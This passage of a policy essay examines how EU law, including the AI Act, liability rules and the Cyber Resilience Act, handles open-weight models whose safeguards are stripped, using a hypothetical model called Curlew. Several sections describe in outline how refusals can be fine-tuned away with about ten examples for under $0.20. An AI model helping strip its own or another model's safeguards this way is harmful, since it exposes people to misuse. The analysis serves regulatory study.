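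### The stranger and the one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who alters a model becomes responsible for it as a provider. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the alteration used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. For Curlew, the line is

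3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

To cross it, the stranger would have to train Curlew on about 5 trillion more tokens. The longest attack on filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens. On Curlew, that would take

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 6.7 × 10^19 operations,

which is about 16,000 times too little. Removing refusals can take far less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the stranger trained Curlew on all of them five times, the alteration would use about 1.1 × 10^16 operations, a hundred-millionth of the amount that would make the stranger a provider.

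Even a serious commercial project might stay below Curlew's line. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on the final training run for its larger model. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that money buys about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a third of the computation needed to reach the line. Four people could also alter a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original training computation, and together double the total without any of them becoming a provider.

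The computation threshold for holding someone responsible for altering a model drops if they don't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it. It becomes a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for a model without systemic risk, and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. A project the size of Thomson Reuters' would cross the first threshold, so a developer that keeps its figures secret can make somebody else responsible. Someone who only removed a model's refusals would stay below both thresholds.

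The Commission has sensible reasons for a high, relative threshold. Training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on people who modify large models. Most modifications are also harmless, and a university that trains Curlew to use Basque shouldn't need a compliance department. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify. The Commission expects more to qualify as people use more computation for fine-tuning.

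But computation measures only the size of a change, and a tiny change can remove a model's main protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a "regulatory blind spot". The Commission's rule of thumb isn't binding, and according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the significance of a change is to be judged case by case. The AI Office could therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had significantly changed that risk. It would have a much weaker case with Curlew, which isn't in that category.

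Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. A provider who has altered a model owes paperwork only for the alteration. If the stranger became the provider of the altered Curlew and released it as open source, they would need a copyright policy and a summary of the added training data, neither of which concerns safety. They would have to test the model only if it counted as a systemic risk.

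Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a newer EU rule that bans AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the rule depends on a system's purpose and protections, it can apply to cheap alterations as well as expensive ones. Legislators could write a similar rule against publishing models altered to help with biological weapons. They would need to define it narrowly, because doctors and security researchers sometimes have good reasons to want fewer refusals.

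To enforce even a well-written rule, the authorities would have to find the person who altered the model. Some developers hide a fingerprint in the weights so that they can recognise altered copies, but Tse and colleagues report that such signals are harder to preserve in open models. A fingerprint would also identify only the original model, so the authorities would need the platform's help to find the person who altered it.

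### Platforms and cloud companies

The Commission treats the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. CEPS proposes giving duties to platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub as well, because nearly everyone gets open models through them. These platforms have staff, bank accounts and reputations to protect, so a fine would matter much more to them than to an unknown uploader.

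A regulator could require a platform to verify people who publish altered versions of powerful models, state which model each version came from, and remove prohibited versions. The platform could also test whether popular versions had lost their safeguards. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, far too many to test thoroughly. But the 3,500 altered models made with the software that the Financial Times investigated averaged about 3,700 downloads, so a platform could start with the ones people use.

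These duties would make the altered Curlew harder for the hospital to find, but they wouldn't stop the gang for long. CEPS accepts that weights spread through mirror sites and torrents, which let users share files directly. If platforms removed every model that rarely refuses requests, they would also drive away legitimate users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found users who wanted to bypass safeguards because they rejected "paternalistic control" over acceptable use. A narrow rule would give such people less reason to move to sites that remove nothing.

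A cloud company knows who is paying, which chips they rent and for how long, but it often can't tell what they are doing. A job using the stranger's ten examples would look like any other short job. A regulator could still require the company to check its customers' identities, keep records and suspend an account after credible evidence of an attack. The AI Act requires little of this from a company that only rents out machines.

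This works less well for small models, which run on a personal computer without involving a cloud company. A gang that wants the most capable models needs a group of expensive chips, which fewer places rent out. According to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with suitable chips in 2024. That is few enough for governments to coordinate, but a gang could still rent chips if one of them was careless.

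### The hospital

The hospital is the easiest party to regulate. Inspectors know its address, it keeps records, and it can't move abroad to avoid a fine. It may become the provider of the finished system under the AI Act by putting it into service, even if no one is responsible for the altered model. A system that advises on prescriptions will probably count as a medical device, and its makers would then have to test it, document it and provide for human supervision.

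According to Mayer Brown, the EU has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. This gives hospitals some incentive to install systems before that date and avoid major changes to them afterwards. The EU's existing law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

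Lawsuits may have an effect sooner. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a company counts as a manufacturer if it sells a product containing AI, puts its name on one or substantially modifies one. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a software company had sold the Lisbon hospital its system, a patient could sue that company, but probably not the stranger who had shared the altered model for free.

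Liability would give the software company a good reason to ask where a model came from and to test it before selling it. That would protect patients, and it might lead developers to publish better evidence to win such customers. But it would put the burden on a company that didn't remove the safeguards, and it would do nothing about the gang, because the last party in a case of deliberate misuse is a criminal whom the police have to find in the ordinary way.

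### What open-source software law does differently

The EU faced a similar problem with ordinary software. Volunteers write much of the code inside commercial products, and they can't take on a manufacturer's duties for every company that uses their work. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, therefore places most duties on companies that sell products and gives lighter duties to "stewards", organisations that support open-source software over the long term. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest start on 11 December 2027.

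A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission notes that stewards don't face administrative fines for breaking these rules, whereas manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Manufacturers must normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years and check the open-source components they use. These duties still apply when a volunteer wrote the faulty code.

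The Act also has a better test for alterations. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a change to software counts as substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that sold a version of Curlew without safeguards would be responsible for that version, however little computation the alteration took.

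The stranger would probably escape that rule too. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't usually treat free software as placed on the market, and it leaves out individuals who give their work away. Under the passage reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 20*, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it commercially either. These exceptions work reasonably well when the main danger is a flaw in a product that somebody sells, but much less well when it is people downloading a model to misuse it.

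Nobel and colleagues found other weaknesses in the comparison with software. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux, a free operating system, so that it works well on their chips, and everyone benefits from the improvements. Outside contributions work less well when a developer releases only a model's weights. Outsiders can't easily trace a model's fault to the training data, a task Nobel and colleagues compare to working out a cake's exact recipe from the finished cake. They may have to ask the original developer to fix the fault.

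This matters for the law because a steward's main job is to receive reports of flaws and organise repairs. If the Lisbon hospital reported Curlew's bad advice, a steward could warn other users and perhaps retrain the model. Thomson Reuters' work on Qwen3.5 suggests that outsiders can correct more than Nobel and colleagues expected in 2024, though the intermediate version became less safe. So a steward could be useful for a model that nobody else maintains, but it couldn't promise the kind of repair users expect for ordinary software.

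### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Because enforcement is difficult, some people argue that restricting open models makes things worse. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who can't get open models lawfully will turn to informal channels, smuggled chips and providers beyond Western regulation. Regulators would then see less, and the danger might not fall. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce some extreme risks, but thinks governments must also offer a supervised alternative.

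The evidence for this is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade controls on chips, but not how many people the controls deterred, or whether people would evade controls on weights. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Such use evades an employer's rules, and many of the tools were presumably closed services that their developers could monitor. Hugging Face grew while publishing models was legal, so its growth isn't evidence of what restrictions do.

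Gomes also cites the failed attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. The comparison works well for weights that are already public, since both are easy to copy. It is weaker for future models, because a small team could write its own encryption program, but very few organisations can replace a frontier model that its developer does not publish.

A more basic problem with the argument is that regulators already can't see what people do with downloaded models on their own machines, so a ban can't make that use much less visible. It could hide the activity of people who now use open models through a monitored hosting service, if they switched to private machines, but running a model privately is inconvenient. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace a supplier's fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and testing.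 Most hospitals and businesses would probably switch to another lawful service. The forum users who want to avoid safeguards are more likely to keep running models privately, and criminals would do so anyway.

A restriction on publishing might therefore make lawful use more visible while the most worrying use stayed hidden. Measuring this would require data on the same group of users before and after a restriction, which Gomes doesn't have. The claim that restrictions make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies is more convincing, because a country that can't train a model has few ways to get one it can keep other than downloading a published one.

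Gomes proposes supervising the chips instead. They would keep a signed record of large training runs, check in periodically with an oversight body and prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models from running. This could help a government check what a developer trained, but it wouldn't have caught the stranger, because a record of only large training runs would miss an alteration made with ten examples. The rule against copying would also conflict with an open licence, which permits copying, and older chips without these features would remain in use for years.

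### Defences where enforcement can't reach

Since nobody can reliably stop the gang from getting Curlew, it makes sense to spend money on limiting the damage. The hospital can install security updates quickly, keep backups that an intruder can't reach and practise working without its computers. Governments can pay for small organisations to do the same. These defences don't require anyone to identify the stranger, and they also work against attackers who use a closed model or no AI at all.

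Early access to closed models would help defenders prepare in the months before open models catch up. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos with a group that included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS objects that this mainly helps companies already large enough to be invited. A public programme could give hospitals, water companies and the maintainers of free software early access, or pay specialists to use the models on their behalf.

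Finding more flaws helps only if somebody can check and fix them. *Demystifying the Mythos* warns that a cheaper model may produce many more suspected flaws but cost more overall if a smaller share of them are real. Suppose a hospital's security team can check 50 reports a week. If half of one model's reports are correct, the team finds 25 real flaws. If a cheaper model produces 300 reports and only 15% are correct, the team can still check only 50 and finds seven or eight. According to the paper, open models are most useful for parts of the job, such as sorting reports and drafting fixes, especially when a company can't send its code to an outside service.

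Defences have limits. Equipment that can't be updated may stay vulnerable for its whole life, and the smallest organisations often have nobody to maintain their defences. In biology, vaccines and better ventilation take years. Backups don't help someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image. Spending on defence is worthwhile under almost any policy on open models, but it can't justify releasing a model whose worst use would outpace every realistic defence.

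### What would make foreign developers comply

Only the government of the country where a developer works can reliably order it to test a model before its weights are released. An international standard therefore has to be one that the United States and China would enforce at home. The two countries have a little common ground. *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026) reports that the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific group APEC, including both countries, signed a statement in July supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance". APEC statements don't bind their signatories, and the two governments would still have to agree on what that phrase means. When President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September, Hedlin complained that open-weight models had attracted surprisingly little attention.

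Beijing might enforce a standard that served China's own interests, as tests for biological weapons would. It would have less reason to hold back a model to protect a Portuguese hospital with poor security.

The standard would also need tests that other countries trust. Few laboratories would send an unpublished model to a rival's government, so a testing institute in the developer's own country could run the tests using methods all members had agreed on. Foreign experts could check the procedure and repeat the tests after the weights were public. If members accepted one another's results, a developer would have to go through this process only once. Gomes cites civil aviation as a precedent, where nearly 200 countries adopted common standards partly because conflicting national rules were a nuisance for everyone.

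Developers and their governments would need something in return for accepting safety standards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections get access to peaceful nuclear technology. In a similar agreement on AI, member countries could make tested models eligible for public purchasing and give their developers easier access to rented chips. The comparison is limited because inspectors can count uranium but not copies of a file, so they would have to do most of their work before a model is released.

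Members could then put pressure on parties outside their reach through those within it. Large platforms and cloud companies could refuse to host or serve a powerful new model without an accepted test result, and hospitals could refuse to buy it. Curlew's developer could still post the weights on its own website, but it would lose most of the users who make publishing worthwhile. Gomes suggests responding to violations in stages, beginning with an order to correct the problem and ending with export controls. A developer should also have to name someone who will answer regulators' questions, even if the model is free.

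This pressure would work only if the standard covered the right models. If an international agreement copied the EU's computation threshold without adding a capability criterion, Curlew's developer could comply without testing anything.
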